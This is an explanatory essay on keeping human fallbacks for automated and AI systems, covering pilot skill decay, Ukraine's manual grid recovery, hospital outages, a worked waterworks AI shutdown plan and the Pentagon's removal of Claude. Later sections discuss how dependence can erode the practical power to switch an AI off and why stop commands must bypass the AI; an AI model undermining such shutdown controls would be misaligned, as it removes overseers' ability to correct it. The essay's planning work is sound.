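Airline pilots have used autopilots for decades, so researchers can study the effects of longer exposure to automation than in medicine. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots, including those who said they seldom practised, could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

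Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual landing approach. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, kept to the approach path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. The two studies are compatible, because a pilot can be less precise than a colleague and still control the aircraft safely. Neither study followed the same pilots for years, so they don't show how fast an individual's skill declines.

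The 747 study is the more worrying of the two for a company that relies on people to take over, because it suggests that a supervisor who can still handle the controls may misjudge what the machine is doing, as the crew of Air France 447 did.

### How Ukrainian crews restored power by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. They remotely opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations, which cut off roughly 225,000 customers. They also disabled devices that carried commands to the substations, so staff could not close the breakers from the control rooms. Crews drove to the substations, switched to manual operation and closed the breakers on site. Power was back within about six hours, but the companies were still running parts of their networks by hand more than two months later.

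All four conditions held. The companies had crews who were close enough to reach the substations and knew how to switch the equipment. It was fairly easy to work out the state of the network, because the attackers had opened breakers but left the heavy equipment undamaged. Most importantly, a person could work the breakers on site without the computers the attackers controlled.

Newer grids often keep manual controls on the breakers, but a company that can switch everything remotely has less reason to employ people who can do it on site. If a crew needs one hour per substation, including the drive, ten crews can switch 30 substations in three hours, but three crews need ten hours. Some functions also have no manual equivalent. Grid operators must balance supply and demand continuously, and they cannot adjust thousands of batteries and solar plants by hand every few seconds. In response to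 what happened in Ukraine, the American Congress ordered a pilot programme in 2019 on whether manual and other non-digital devices could protect the most critical parts of the grid.

Attackers can also make manual recovery dangerous. In December 2016, another attack cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour, until engineers restored it by hand. The security company Dragos later argued that the attackers had also tried to disable the equipment that protects the lines from dangerous currents, so that reconnecting them by hand could cause physical damage. That part of the attack failed. Manual controls are therefore safest where the protective equipment is also independent of the control system.

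### What keeps the ability alive

Bainbridge's preferred remedy was to let supervisors run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. Some would welcome this. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop the staff switching it to manual. The comparison between short-haul and long-haul pilots supports regular practice, but the colonoscopy studies don't show clearly how much is enough. After AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did 47% of their recorded examinations without it. If AI did cause their decline, working without it almost half the time was not enough to prevent that. People may also do the job less well than the system while they practise.

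Simulator drills avoid that risk and can include faults too dangerous to create on real equipment. Bainbridge writes that a very simple simulator can teach how a plant generally behaves, but fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded about one second faster the second time they had to take over in an experiment. That is a large gain from one rehearsal, but some of it may have come from drivers expecting another request, and the finding does not show whether the benefit lasts for months.

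No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended preparing people for extreme situations by teaching them general strategies rather than specific responses. She thought it inconsistent to train staff to follow written procedures and then rely on their intelligence when the procedures do not fit.

New staff raise a different problem, because they may never have done the work without the system. The limited evidence from medicine is more encouraging than Bainbridge expected. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on measures of colonoscopy quality than doctors trained conventionally. The study covered only six doctors, too few to separate the effect of the training from differences in talent.

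Keeping staff in jobs that automation has made unnecessary ensures that people are there to take over. Ukraine is the clearest example of the value of this, but it is only one case, and there is no comparable company that had cut its crews. Keeping the jobs does not preserve skills if staff spend every shift watching a screen. It is also expensive, as NATS's estimate for extra typists showed. A cheaper option is to keep a smaller group that practises only the tasks that cannot wait.

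## What happens to patients when hospital systems go down?

When a hospital's computers fail, nurses and doctors are ready to take over using paper, telephones and messengers. These outages happen often enough for researchers to measure their effects. Economists have compared deaths during outages with deaths at hospitals whose computers kept working. This is probably the best measurement in any industry of the harm people suffer when a digital system stops working.

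Most of this evidence concerns patient records and networks, and very little concerns AI. A cyberattack can remove records, scans and telephones at once, which everyone on the ward soon notices, while a single AI tool may stop without anyone noticing because the other systems still work. Death rates from cyberattacks therefore cannot be used to estimate the deaths from losing one AI tool. The practical findings apply better to AI, especially those on how long repairs take and how much a hospital depends on neighbouring hospitals that still work.

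### Deaths during ransomware attacks

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays the attackers. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked a database of attacks on American hospitals to billing records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. An earlier draft (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) counted 74 attacks affecting 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

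The researchers focused on patients who were already in hospital when staff discovered the attack, because turning ambulances away changes the mix of patients a hospital admits afterwards. They mainly compared the attacked hospitals with similar ones in the same state but in a different hospital market, which would not receive the diverted patients. A second comparison group was made up of hospitals attacked at least five weeks later.

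Patients who are still in hospital on a given day are sicker, on average, than those whose stay has already ended, so they die more often even if nothing goes wrong. Neprash and colleagues found that this gap in death rates, before adjusting for patients' age, illnesses and treatment, was 2.8 percentage points at the comparison hospitals and about 4.0 points at the attacked ones. The difference of 1.2 points is the estimated effect of the attack.

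The adjusted estimates are similar. The 95% intervals below follow from the published standard errors.

| Comparison group | Average death rate | Rise in deaths (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched hospitals | 3.74% | 1.27 | 0.41 to 2.13 |
| Matched hospitals, without the two largest attacks | 3.79% | 1.15 | −0.03 to 2.33 |
| Hospitals attacked later | 3.64% | 1.40 | 0.52 to 2.28 |
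| Hospitals attacked later, without the two largest attacks | 3.65% | 1.26 | 0.14 to 2.38 |

A rise of 1.27 percentage points in the death rate is a relative increase of about a third, or one more death for every 79 patients in hospital when the attack began. The true relative increase could plausibly be anywhere between 11% and 57%.

The estimate also depends on which hospitals the researchers compare. In the draft, McGlave and colleagues found a rise of only 0.77 points compared with other hospitals in the same state, a result that chance would produce about 7% of the time if attacks had no effect. The later version uses more closely matched hospitals, so its larger figure is probably better. In the draft, they also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days. Some patients may have died a little earlier than they otherwise would have, or the longer period may have hidden a real effect.

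Two findings still give good reasons to believe that the attacks killed people. Nothing the researchers measured about a hospital consistently predicted when attackers would strike. In the draft, the rise was also larger, at 1.28 to 1.87 points, in the 31 attacks that led to news reports of diverted ambulances or delayed care.

After a ransomware attack, the number of patients at a hospital fell by 17 to 24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). McGlave and colleagues found no change in the number of clinicians at work, but ambulance arrivals dropped by 26% and outpatient imaging revenue by 44%, although lost paperwork may explain part of the drop in revenue. The hospitals had their usual staff and fewer new patients, yet their existing patients were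 more likely to die. The most likely causes are slower tests and missing information. Staff were present and skilled, which are two of the four conditions for a human fallback, but they lacked a third, knowledge of the current state. Researchers cannot tell from billing records which missing system did the most harm.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Hospitals had installed CrowdStrike's software to protect against cyberattacks. The American Hospital Association (2024) reported that day that some hospitals had delayed and cancelled procedures, while others had little or no disruption. Staff had to restore the affected computers by hand.

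*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully et al., JAMA Network Open, 2025) reports the results of internet scans for services that had gone offline at 2,232 American hospitals. The scans showed disruption at 759 of them (34%). Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 directly concerned patients, including access to health records, medical images and fetal monitoring. More than half of the services were back within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days.

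The scans could detect only services visible from the public internet, so they missed equipment that communicates entirely within a hospital. They also contained no patient data, so the study cannot show whether anybody died or waited longer for treatment. CrowdStrike rejected the findings because the researchers had not checked whether the affected networks used its software, and because a Microsoft cloud service had failed around the same time. Those are fair objections to blaming CrowdStrike for every disruption, but the hospitals lost the services whatever the cause.

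### How staff work without the computers

A downtime procedure replaces the electronic record with paper and people. Details differ between hospitals, but the work usually goes like this:

1. A manager declares downtime. Staff on each ward fetch a box of blank forms, and somebody announces the change so that nobody waits for an electronic order.
2. Nurses print charts from a read-only copy of the records. The copy contains recent drug lists, allergies and test results, and it sits on a designated computer with its own printer and emergency power.
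3. Doctors write orders on paper. A pharmacist checks each prescription by hand for allergies and dangerous combinations, which the software normally does.
4. Runners carry blood samples, prescriptions and results between the wards, the laboratory and the pharmacy. Laboratory staff phone the ward at once if a result is life-threatening.
5. Managers cancel operations that can wait and ask ambulance crews to take some or all patients elsewhere, which is called diversion.
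6. After the repair, staff enter what happened into the electronic record, starting with drugs and allergies, and scan much of the rest.

Each manual step is slower than the electronic version. SecureWorld (2024) reports that delivering laboratory results by hand delays treatment, and that nurses who can't monitor patients remotely may miss a sudden deterioration. McGlave and colleagues mention that during a 2022 cyberattack on an American hospital chain, emergency nurses at a Washington State hospital reportedly called 911 because they had more patients than they could look after.

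The read-only copy is most useful in the first hours, because it becomes more out of date as the outage continues and has no information on patients who arrived after the outage began. The copy must also be independent of the main system. If the designated computer runs the same security software as every other computer, a faulty update like CrowdStrike's can crash it too.

When the electronic record comes back, it looks current but lacks everything that happened during the outage until staff enter it. A nurse who relies on it may repeat a dose that a colleague has already given. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients and staff make 40 entries a day for each. A three-day outage leaves 12,000 entries, which take 200 hours to type at one minute each. A four-week outage leaves 112,000 entries, or nearly 1,900 hours of typing.

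Hospitals have often planned for much shorter outages. The 2016 edition of the US government's SAFER guide to contingency planning suggested that a ward keep enough paper forms for at least eight hours. In 2023 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, advised them to prepare for four weeks or longer without critical technology.

### Four weeks of downtime in New Hampshire

Monadnock Community Hospital, in southern New Hampshire, detected network trouble on 8 November 2026. New Hampshire Public Radio's *A 'cyber incident' is disrupting services at Monadnock Community Hospital* (2026) reported that a server outage had limited the hospital's computing. *Monadnock Community Hospital restores phone network; other systems stay down* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported that the telephones were also out for nearly a week. A downtime procedure relies heavily on telephones, because a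 laboratory that can't phone a ward has to send someone in person.

The hospital cancelled all elective surgery and outpatient laboratory and imaging appointments. Its emergency department stayed open to people who came on their own, and staff transferred those who needed advanced care. The hospital first said the outage might last until 18 November, then until 30 November. McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Monadnock Community Hospital continues fight to restore systems* that by early December the hospital had restored only what its leaders called smaller programs and was no longer giving an end date. The outage has already lasted longer than the three weeks that patient numbers typically took to recover in the ransomware study.

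Ambulances have been going to hospitals other than Monadnock since 9 November. By early December, the neighbouring Cheshire Medical Center was asking crews to take noncritical patients to other hospitals when safe, according to EMS1's *Cyber incident puts N.H. hospital on diversion, stresses another* (2026). Diversion uses the neighbouring hospital as the backup, but Cheshire has no obvious reason to keep spare beds in case Monadnock's computers fail.

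Several other American hospitals have had similar trouble this autumn:

- UNM Health System diverted ambulances in October. It runs the only top-level trauma centre in New Mexico, according to EMS1's *Cyberattack forces N.M.'s only Level 1 trauma center to divert ambulances* (2026), so no other hospital in the state offers the same care.
- Community Medical Center in Nebraska switched to paper and diverted critical patients while it replaced its computers and network, as DysruptionHub reported in *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026).
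- Ridgecrest Regional Hospital in California took its own systems offline after an incident, and its pharmacy warned of delays, according to DysruptionHub's *Ridgecrest Regional Hospital in California takes systems offline after cyber incident* (2026). This was a deliberate shutdown, which can stop an attack from spreading but interrupts care in the same way.

In the ransomware study, Neprash and colleagues estimated that the death rate at the nearest hospitals rose by 0.03 points, which is close to zero, although the data could not rule out a rise of about 0.9 points. Diverting patients seems to work reasonably well when one hospital fails and others are close by. It works much less well when a shared supplier fails, because the neighbouring hospital may lose its computers at the same time. The American Hospital Association noted that local emergency call centres also went down in the CrowdStrike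 outage, which makes it harder to direct ambulances.

### Ventilators and insulin pumps

Paper procedures cannot replace a ventilator, so machines that keep people alive have their own backups, most of which do not need the hospital's network.

The international standard for intensive-care ventilators, ISO 80601-2-12, requires a battery that can run the machine for at least 30 minutes and an alarm if the power supply fails. Manufacturers must also warn hospitals that a patient may die if staff have no other means of ventilation within reach, such as a hand-operated bag. The battery keeps the ventilator running during a power cut. If the ventilator itself fails, staff can use the bag, which doesn't depend on the machine's electronics or software.

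A cyberattack normally leaves a ventilator running, but it can cut the link that sends the ventilator's alarms to a central desk or to nurses' phones. The alarm then sounds only at the bedside, so the ward needs somebody close enough to hear it.

Hand ventilation can continue as long as there are people to do it. During the Copenhagen polio epidemic of 1952, about 1,500 students took turns squeezing bags to ventilate patients, at times 70 at once. A modern ward with 12 ventilated patients would need 12 people at any moment, or 48 a day in six-hour shifts, and few hospitals could find them quickly.

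An automated insulin pump is closer to a fully autonomous system. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and a program adjusts the insulin dose without asking the patient. If the sensor readings stop, the pump returns to a preset dose. The Omnipod 5 delivers insulin at the preset rate or the rate its program had been using, whichever is lower. The designers probably chose the lower rate because too much insulin can make a person unconscious fairly quickly, while too little usually takes hours to become dangerous.

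The preset dose is a degraded mode that keeps the patient reasonably safe but controls glucose less well. FDA rules for pumps that work with a separate controller require manufacturers to keep treatment safe when the connection fails and when it returns. A controller that reconnects without a record of the insulin already delivered could order too much, just as a nurse could repeat a dose after a hospital outage.

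A preset dose doesn't help if the whole pump stops. In 2024 the manufacturer Tandem recalled a version of its phone app that kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery. Some pumps shut down earlier than their users expected, and the FDA listed 224 reported injuries. The automatic program and the preset dose both needed that battery, so one fault could stop both. The remaining fallback was a glucose meter and an insulin pen, which help only if the patient has them nearby and notices that the pump has stopped.

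### When the AI stops but the records stay online

Some hospital AI has no device or alarm of its own. A sepsis tool, for example, continually checks patients' electronic records and alerts staff to anyone who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Other tools sort alarms from bedside monitors, so nurses receive urgent ones first and never hear many of the false ones.

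When a sepsis tool stops, it sends no alerts, so nurses may mistake the failure for a quiet night. The tool can also fail silently while its software is still running. For instance, if the laboratory renames a test, the tool may stop receiving the result and calculate a misleadingly low score. An alarm-sorting tool that fails may pass on every alarm, including many false ones, or pass on none, in which case a patient's heart may stop without anyone hearing an alarm.

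An ordinary downtime plan misses such failures because it starts only when the record becomes unavailable. Here the record still works, so nobody declares downtime or opens the box of forms. The forms would help little anyway, because they replace the record, not the tool's alerts about which patient to check. The remedy works like a railway track circuit. The tool sends a regular signal while it is receiving complete data, and if the signal stops, every screen that normally shows its alerts displays a warning.

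How much an outage harms patients depends on how well the tool worked. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested an early version of a widely used sepsis tool, made by the electronic records supplier Epic, at a Michigan hospital. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It also flagged some patients whom doctors had missed, but they made up only 7% of all sepsis cases. In a hospital with 1,000 cases a year, that would be about 70 patients, or between one and two for each week that the tool is down without anyone noticing.

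Hospitals lose more when a better tool goes down. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied a sepsis tool called TREWS at five American hospitals. Among patients it had flagged, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Part of that difference may be because attentive staff both answer alerts quickly and give better care. Neither study measured what happens when a tool suddenly goes down. That could be worse than never having had the tool if staff have lost the habit of looking for the signs themselves.

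Wells and Park (2026) note in *AI Comes for Nursing* that researchers know little about how hospitals integrate AI tools on wards and who bears the risk. They also argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible for an error. This uncertainty makes a shutdown harder, since a nurse who distrusts a tool may not know who is allowed to turn it off.

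### Designing the off switch before launch

Some American hospitals now decide how to switch an AI tool off before they start using it. Bruce (2026) describes this practice in *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, citing Hasan Ahmad, a doctor at Parkview Health, and other managers of hospital technology. Their accounts are not a survey, so they do not establish how many hospitals have tested such a switch.

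Many clinical tools are built into the electronic record. If a hospital can stop a faulty sepsis tool only by disconnecting the record, it has to choose between bad alerts and a full downtime. A separate switch for each tool avoids this, and is easiest to add while the hospital is still negotiating with the supplier and connecting the software.

A switch can also stop the alerts while the tool keeps calculating scores. Engineers can then compare the scores with what happens to patients and find the fault without exposing anyone to wrong advice. For an alarm-sorting tool, the off position should send every alarm directly to the nurses. The extra noise is less dangerous than missing alarms, provided that enough nurses are present to respond.

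For a sepsis tool, the obvious fallback is a fixed scoring chart such as the Modified Early Warning Score, which a nurse can fill in by hand. It assigns points for signs like a fast pulse or low blood pressure. If this takes three extra minutes per patient every four hours, a hospital with 300 patients needs another 90 hours of nursing a day, or seven and a half 12-hour shifts. A hospital that cut its monitoring staff when it bought the tool would have to find those nurses on the day it switches the tool off.

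## How should an organisation prepare to switch a system off?

An organisation needs to write and test its shutdown procedure while the system still works. If a hospital starts looking for extra nurses on the day it switches off a sepsis tool, it is too late.

In this invented example, an AI at a waterworks sets the chlorine dose for a town's drinking water. The works treats 1,000 cubic metres an hour, and its tank holds 6,000 cubic metres of treated water, or about six hours' supply. On each of two parallel treatment lines, the AI sets a main dosing pump, and a simple controller with a fixed setting can run a standby pump. If the standby pumps fail too, technicians can dose by hand. Each cubic metre needs between 1.5 and 3 grams of chlorine. At night nobody is on site, but a duty supervisor is on call.

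### What has to continue, and for how long

The managers first list everything the AI does, how long the works can operate without it, and the minimum acceptable service while it is off.

| Function of the AI | Longest interruption | Minimum service |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the chlorine dose | 4 hours | A fixed dose of 2 grams per cubic metre |
| Checking the treated water and raising an alarm | 1 hour | A technician tests a sample every hour |
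| Ordering chlorine | 10 days | A manager phones the supplier |

Dosing can stop for four hours rather than six because morning demand reaches 1,500 cubic metres an hour, which would empty a full tank in four hours. When dosing stops, a valve that works without the AI closes to keep untreated water out of the tank.

The second row is easy to forget. If the AI both sets the dose and checks the result, stopping it also removes the alarm. An hour without checks is tolerable because an hour of wrongly dosed water fills at most a sixth of the tank, so staff can still correct it.

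The minimum service is less than the AI provides. Each standby pump delivers one kilogram of chlorine an hour, which is right for a total flow of 1,000 cubic metres an hour. The dose would drop below 1.5 grams per cubic metre if the flow rose above 1,333 cubic metres an hour, and would exceed 3 grams if it fell below 667. Staff therefore hold the flow steady and let the tank absorb changes in demand. They also have to raise the setting by hand after heavy rain, when dirtier river water needs more chlorine.

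### Who may order the stop

The procedure names one person on each shift who may stop the AI immediately without asking anyone, and a deputy in case that person is unreachable. At the waterworks, the duty supervisor has this authority. The operations manager decides on planned shutdowns, which can wait for a quiet night and a full tank.

The supervisor also needs a written rule for when to act, such as two test results in a row outside the permitted range. Without one, a supervisor has to decide at three in the morning whether an odd reading justifies waking four colleagues. If the AI's supplier or a regulator orders a stop, the order should also go to the supervisor, because the supplier does not know how full the tank is.

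### Starting the fallback before stopping the AI

In a planned shutdown, the organisation starts the fallback before it switches the main system off. Technicians run each standby pump into a measuring vessel for ten minutes and check that it delivers about 167 grams of chlorine. They use a vessel because connecting the standby pump while the main pump is still running would give the water a double dose of 4 grams per cubic metre.

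Next, they hand over one line at a time. They switch the first line to its standby pump while the AI continues to dose the second. If tests over the next two hours are normal, they switch the second line too. A mistake during those two hours affects only half of the water.

If the AI is overdosing dangerously, the supervisor has to stop dosing at once, before the fallback is running. The valve closes, and the town uses stored water while staff start the fallback. On the worst night, a technician needs 15 minutes to respond to the call, 45 to drive to the works, 15 to start the standby pumps and 45 to test the water, which makes two hours. If the pumps don't work, setting up and testing hand dosing takes another hour and a half, bringing the total to three and a half of the four hours available.

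### Staff for the gap, and conditions for restart

While the works runs on fixed settings, one technician must be on site day and night. That means 14 twelve-hour shifts a week, which requires four people working up to four shifts each. Hand dosing takes two technicians at a time, so it requires seven people. If the works has only four trained technicians, their 16 shifts a week cover four days of hand dosing. The managers therefore need an agreement with a neighbouring works before the fifth day.

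Pressure to restart grows as the staff get tired, so the managers should set the conditions in advance. At the waterworks, they could require that:

- engineers have found the cause and removed it, since NATS's flight-plan computers stopped again each time they received the same faulty plan
- the AI has current data on the tank level, the water quality and every change that staff made while it was off
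- the AI has calculated doses for two days without controlling the pumps, and staff have compared its doses with their own test results
- somebody whose budget does not benefit from the restart has approved it

The AI then takes back one line at a time, and the standby pumps stay ready.

### If the tank holds only one hour of water

With 1,000 cubic metres in storage, the morning peak empties the tank in 40 minutes. The technician who needs an hour to reach the works arrives 20 minutes after the taps run dry. The same AI and the same pumps now require a different plan:

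| | Six hours stored | One hour stored |
|---|---|---|
| Time available at peak demand | 4 hours | 40 minutes |
| First fallback | A technician drives in and starts the standby pumps | The standby pumps start automatically, or somebody on site starts them |
| If that fails | Hand dosing | A second set of standby pumps, because hand dosing takes 90 minutes to set up and test |
| Checking the water | A test every hour | A chlorine meter with its own alarm, because one bad hour can fill the whole tank |

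Even stopping the system first and arranging the fallback afterwards becomes dangerous, because the supervisor has only minutes to discover that a standby pump is broken. A larger tank would solve most of these problems without changing the software.

### Keeping the stop command outside the system

The command that stops the AI must not pass through the AI. A stop button on the AI's screen is useless if the software has frozen, and an intruder who controls the software can disable the button. At the waterworks, a switch on the pump panel cuts the AI's signal to the main pumps, and they stop. The supervisor can also operate the switch from home over a mobile link that does not use the works' network.

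Communications and instructions need the same separation. In October 2021 a command sent during routine maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet for about six hours. The failure also disabled many of the tools engineers used to diagnose outages, and they lost more time getting into the buildings to work on the machines directly. Monadnock Community Hospital lost its telephones along with its computers.

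The waterworks therefore keeps printed instructions and a paper list of phone numbers beside the pumps, and the doors open with a metal key. If technicians normally ask an AI assistant how to set a pump, the managers should check whether it runs on the model they are about to switch off.

### What government guidance asks for

Cyber security agencies from seven countries, led by CISA in the United States and ASD's ACSC in Australia, have issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and breakers. They tell infrastructure operators to make sure that every process using AI can return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should also set thresholds for switching back, for instance when the AI's outputs become too inaccurate. Their safety and emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

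The guidance warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It recommends training them to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. It also advises operators to keep control over when AI features are switched off in their contracts with suppliers, and to ask whether the product can work without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud. The agencies urge caution with any AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before an operator notices. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

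The guidance is voluntary, and it sets the right goals but doesn't give a manager at the waterworks a procedure. It contains no threshold values and doesn't require a named person who may order a stop. It also doesn't recommend that operators work out the longest interruption they can tolerate, arrange staff to cover it, rehearse with the AI off or set conditions for restart.

The agencies have a fair excuse for leaving out the numbers, because one document covers everything from dams to traffic control, and a railway has no use for a chlorine threshold. But they could have asked each operator to set its own. The main worked example is also an easy one, because it concerns an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and most operators could do without its advice for a day.

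### Drills with the system switched off

Managers can talk through a shutdown in a meeting, which costs little and may reveal that two people each expect the other to call the supplier. To discover faults such as a seized standby pump, staff have to switch the AI off and run the works without it.

A first drill at the waterworks might find that the fixed setting dates from before the town grew, that the only key to the chlorine store is in somebody's car, or that the valve closes only on a command from the AI. Any of these problems is easy to fix in advance but could use up the whole four hours in an emergency. Drills also replace guesses in the plan, such as the 45-minute drive, with measured times.

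The works also needs at least one drill that lasts through a change of shift. A one-hour drill tests the switch and the pumps, but not whether the night shift can read the day shift's notes.

Facebook's engineers had regularly rehearsed losing a data centre or a whole region, which helped them restore services gradually after the 2021 outage without overloading the equipment. But they had never rehearsed losing the network that connected all the data centres, which is what failed.

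Drills can also cause the harm they are meant to prevent. In April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear plant tested whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until the emergency diesel generators took over. They had switched off several safety systems for the test, and the reactor, which was already unstable when the test began, exploded. The plant had good reason to test its backup power, but the operators went ahead after conditions had moved far from the plan.

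A waterworks can make a drill much safer than a real shutdown. Staff can choose a night with low demand and a full tank, switch one line first, and agree beforehand on the test result at which they will stop. Most importantly, the AI still works and can take over again if the fallback fails. That isn't possible after a real fault or a supplier's withdrawal, so it is far better to discover a broken pump during a drill.

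### Why people may not use their power to stop a system

A waterworks without a usable fallback still has a supervisor with the authority to stop the AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that such authority can lose its practical value, because an organisation with the legal right and physical access to switch a system off may still hesitate if it has no workable alternative. Their paper is mainly about global catastrophes, but this argument applies equally to a town's water supply.

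Nobody has to be careless or greedy for this to happen. Suppose that a dosing fault would cost £1 million in illness and repairs if the AI kept running. With a tested fallback, stopping the AI costs £5,000 in overtime. Without one, the works has to tell the whole town to boil its water, at a cost of £300,000. A supervisor who compares expected costs should stop the AI when

p × H > S

where p is the probability that the AI is really faulty, H is the harm if a faulty AI keeps running, and S is the cost of stopping it. With the fallback, the supervisor should stop at any probability above 0.5%. Without it, the probability has to exceed 30%. If an odd reading suggests a 5% chance of a fault, the first supervisor stops the AI and the second keeps it running, and both have made a sensible decision.

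The pressure on the supervisor to leave the AI running is probably stronger than this calculation suggests. Everyone in town sees a boil-water notice, and the supervisor gets the blame if the AI turns out to have been fine. Switching the AI off also tends to become more disruptive over the years as technicians leave and the standby pumps age, although the supervisor's written authority to do it stays the same.

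Sienicki and Sienicki think this outcome can be avoided through independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested transition procedures, all of which reduce S. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often dependence has prevented a shutdown. Such cases are hard to count because a supervisor who decides against a shutdown rarely records the decision.

### When many organisations depend on one AI model

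The best-documented withdrawal of a widely used AI model from a large organisation is that of Claude from the US Department of Defense. In February 2026 the department got into a dispute with Claude's supplier, the American company Anthropic, which wanted to bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. According to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, President Trump told most government agencies to stop using Claude immediately but gave the Pentagon six months because military platforms already contained it.

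CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported that Claude was the only such model on the Pentagon's classified systems at the time. It mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports, and sources said the military was using it in the war on Iran. A memo of 6 March called Anthropic's products an "unacceptable supply chain risk" and ordered their removal within 180 days. One official could grant exemptions, but only for critical work with "no viable alternative".

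The deadline then moved from 27 August to 2 September and finally to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that about 90% of the classified work had moved by early September. By October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The whole process took about seven months.

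This fits the dependence argument. Agencies that could manage without Claude had to stop at once, while the department that relied on it most kept using a product it had called an unacceptable risk. The exemption rule made this official policy by allowing continued use only where no fallback existed. But the case is weak evidence about emergencies, because the dispute was over contract terms. Claude had not malfunctioned, so the Pentagon had time for an orderly move. Emil Michael, the official in charge of its technology, told reporters that being "solely reliant on one model" had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

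A withdrawal can also come without notice. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government order to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Its other models kept working. The two models had been on the market for only three days (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), so few customers can have come to depend on them. The same order a year after launch could have done much more harm.

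An older model from the same company was a good enough fallback in June, but it would not have helped the Pentagon, which had to give up all of Anthropic's products. A model from another company would have, but even that kind of backup was unreliable on 3 September 2026. Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all had outages that afternoon, according to Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026). Claude's lasted nearly three hours and ChatGPT's more than two, overlapping for about an hour and a half. More than 35,000 people in the United States reported problems with ChatGPT, according to Tiwari's *Global AI Blackout* (2026). Services from different companies can fail together even without a shared cause, because users who lose one may move to another and overload it.

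Monitor remarked that, surprisingly, the world did not stop during the three-hour outage. That is reassuring, but an outage this short is a mild test. The waterworks with six hours of stored water could have supplied the town throughout without taking any action, although the one with an hour's supply would have needed its standby pumps.

A longer withdrawal would also use up fallbacks that organisations share without realising it. Suppose 50 waterworks use the same AI model, and each has arranged for the same contractor to send two technicians in an emergency. Each waterworks can pass its own drill, but if the model is withdrawn, they will need 100 technicians on the same day, and the contractor employs ten. Only a joint drill, or a regulator who reads all 50 plans, would reveal the shortage.

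The dependence argument also applies to whoever decides on the withdrawal. A government that suspects a widely used model is dangerous has to consider the consequences of stopping it for every user at once, and it probably doesn't know which users run waterworks. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists ways to shut down dangerous AI in an emergency, from switching off data centres to cutting parts of the electricity grid. It calls for fail-safe mechanisms in infrastructure to contain failures that AI might cause, but it includes no plan for services that would lose an AI they depend on.

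Suppliers could make such a decision easier by recording which customers use a model for safety-critical work and building a way to cut off those customers separately. In a less urgent case, the supplier could cut off ordinary users first and give each waterworks a few hours to start its pumps. In June, an order that covered only foreign nationals ended access for everyone.

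## Why can it pay a company to leave out a backup?

In an invented example, a company runs an autonomous system with a 1% chance each year of a failure that causes $500 million of harm, so the expected loss is $5 million a year. A backup costing $2 million a year would cut that loss by 90%, to $0.5 million. The backup is worth buying for society because it prevents $4.5 million of expected harm a year, more than it costs.

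But if the system fails, the company pays only $100 million of the $500 million, and other people bear the rest. The backup cuts the company's average loss from $1 million a year to $0.1 million, a saving of $0.9 million. Leaving the backup out makes the company $1.1 million a year better off and everyone else $3.6 million a year worse off.

A company that compares only average costs buys a backup if

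r × p × B > C

where r is the share of the risk that the backup removes, p is the yearly chance of the loss, B is the part of the loss that the company bears, and C is the yearly cost. In the example, B has to exceed about $222 million, or 44% of the total. Below that, the company can do the calculation correctly and still make a choice that is bad for everyone else.

### Emergency crews as an unpaid backup

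The simplest reason for a small B is that the harm falls on people outside the company. During the San Francisco blackout, firefighters and dispatchers had to deal with stalled Waymo cars. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" the development and operation of automated vehicles. A hospital provides a similar subsidy when it accepts ambulances diverted from a neighbouring hospital during a computer outage.

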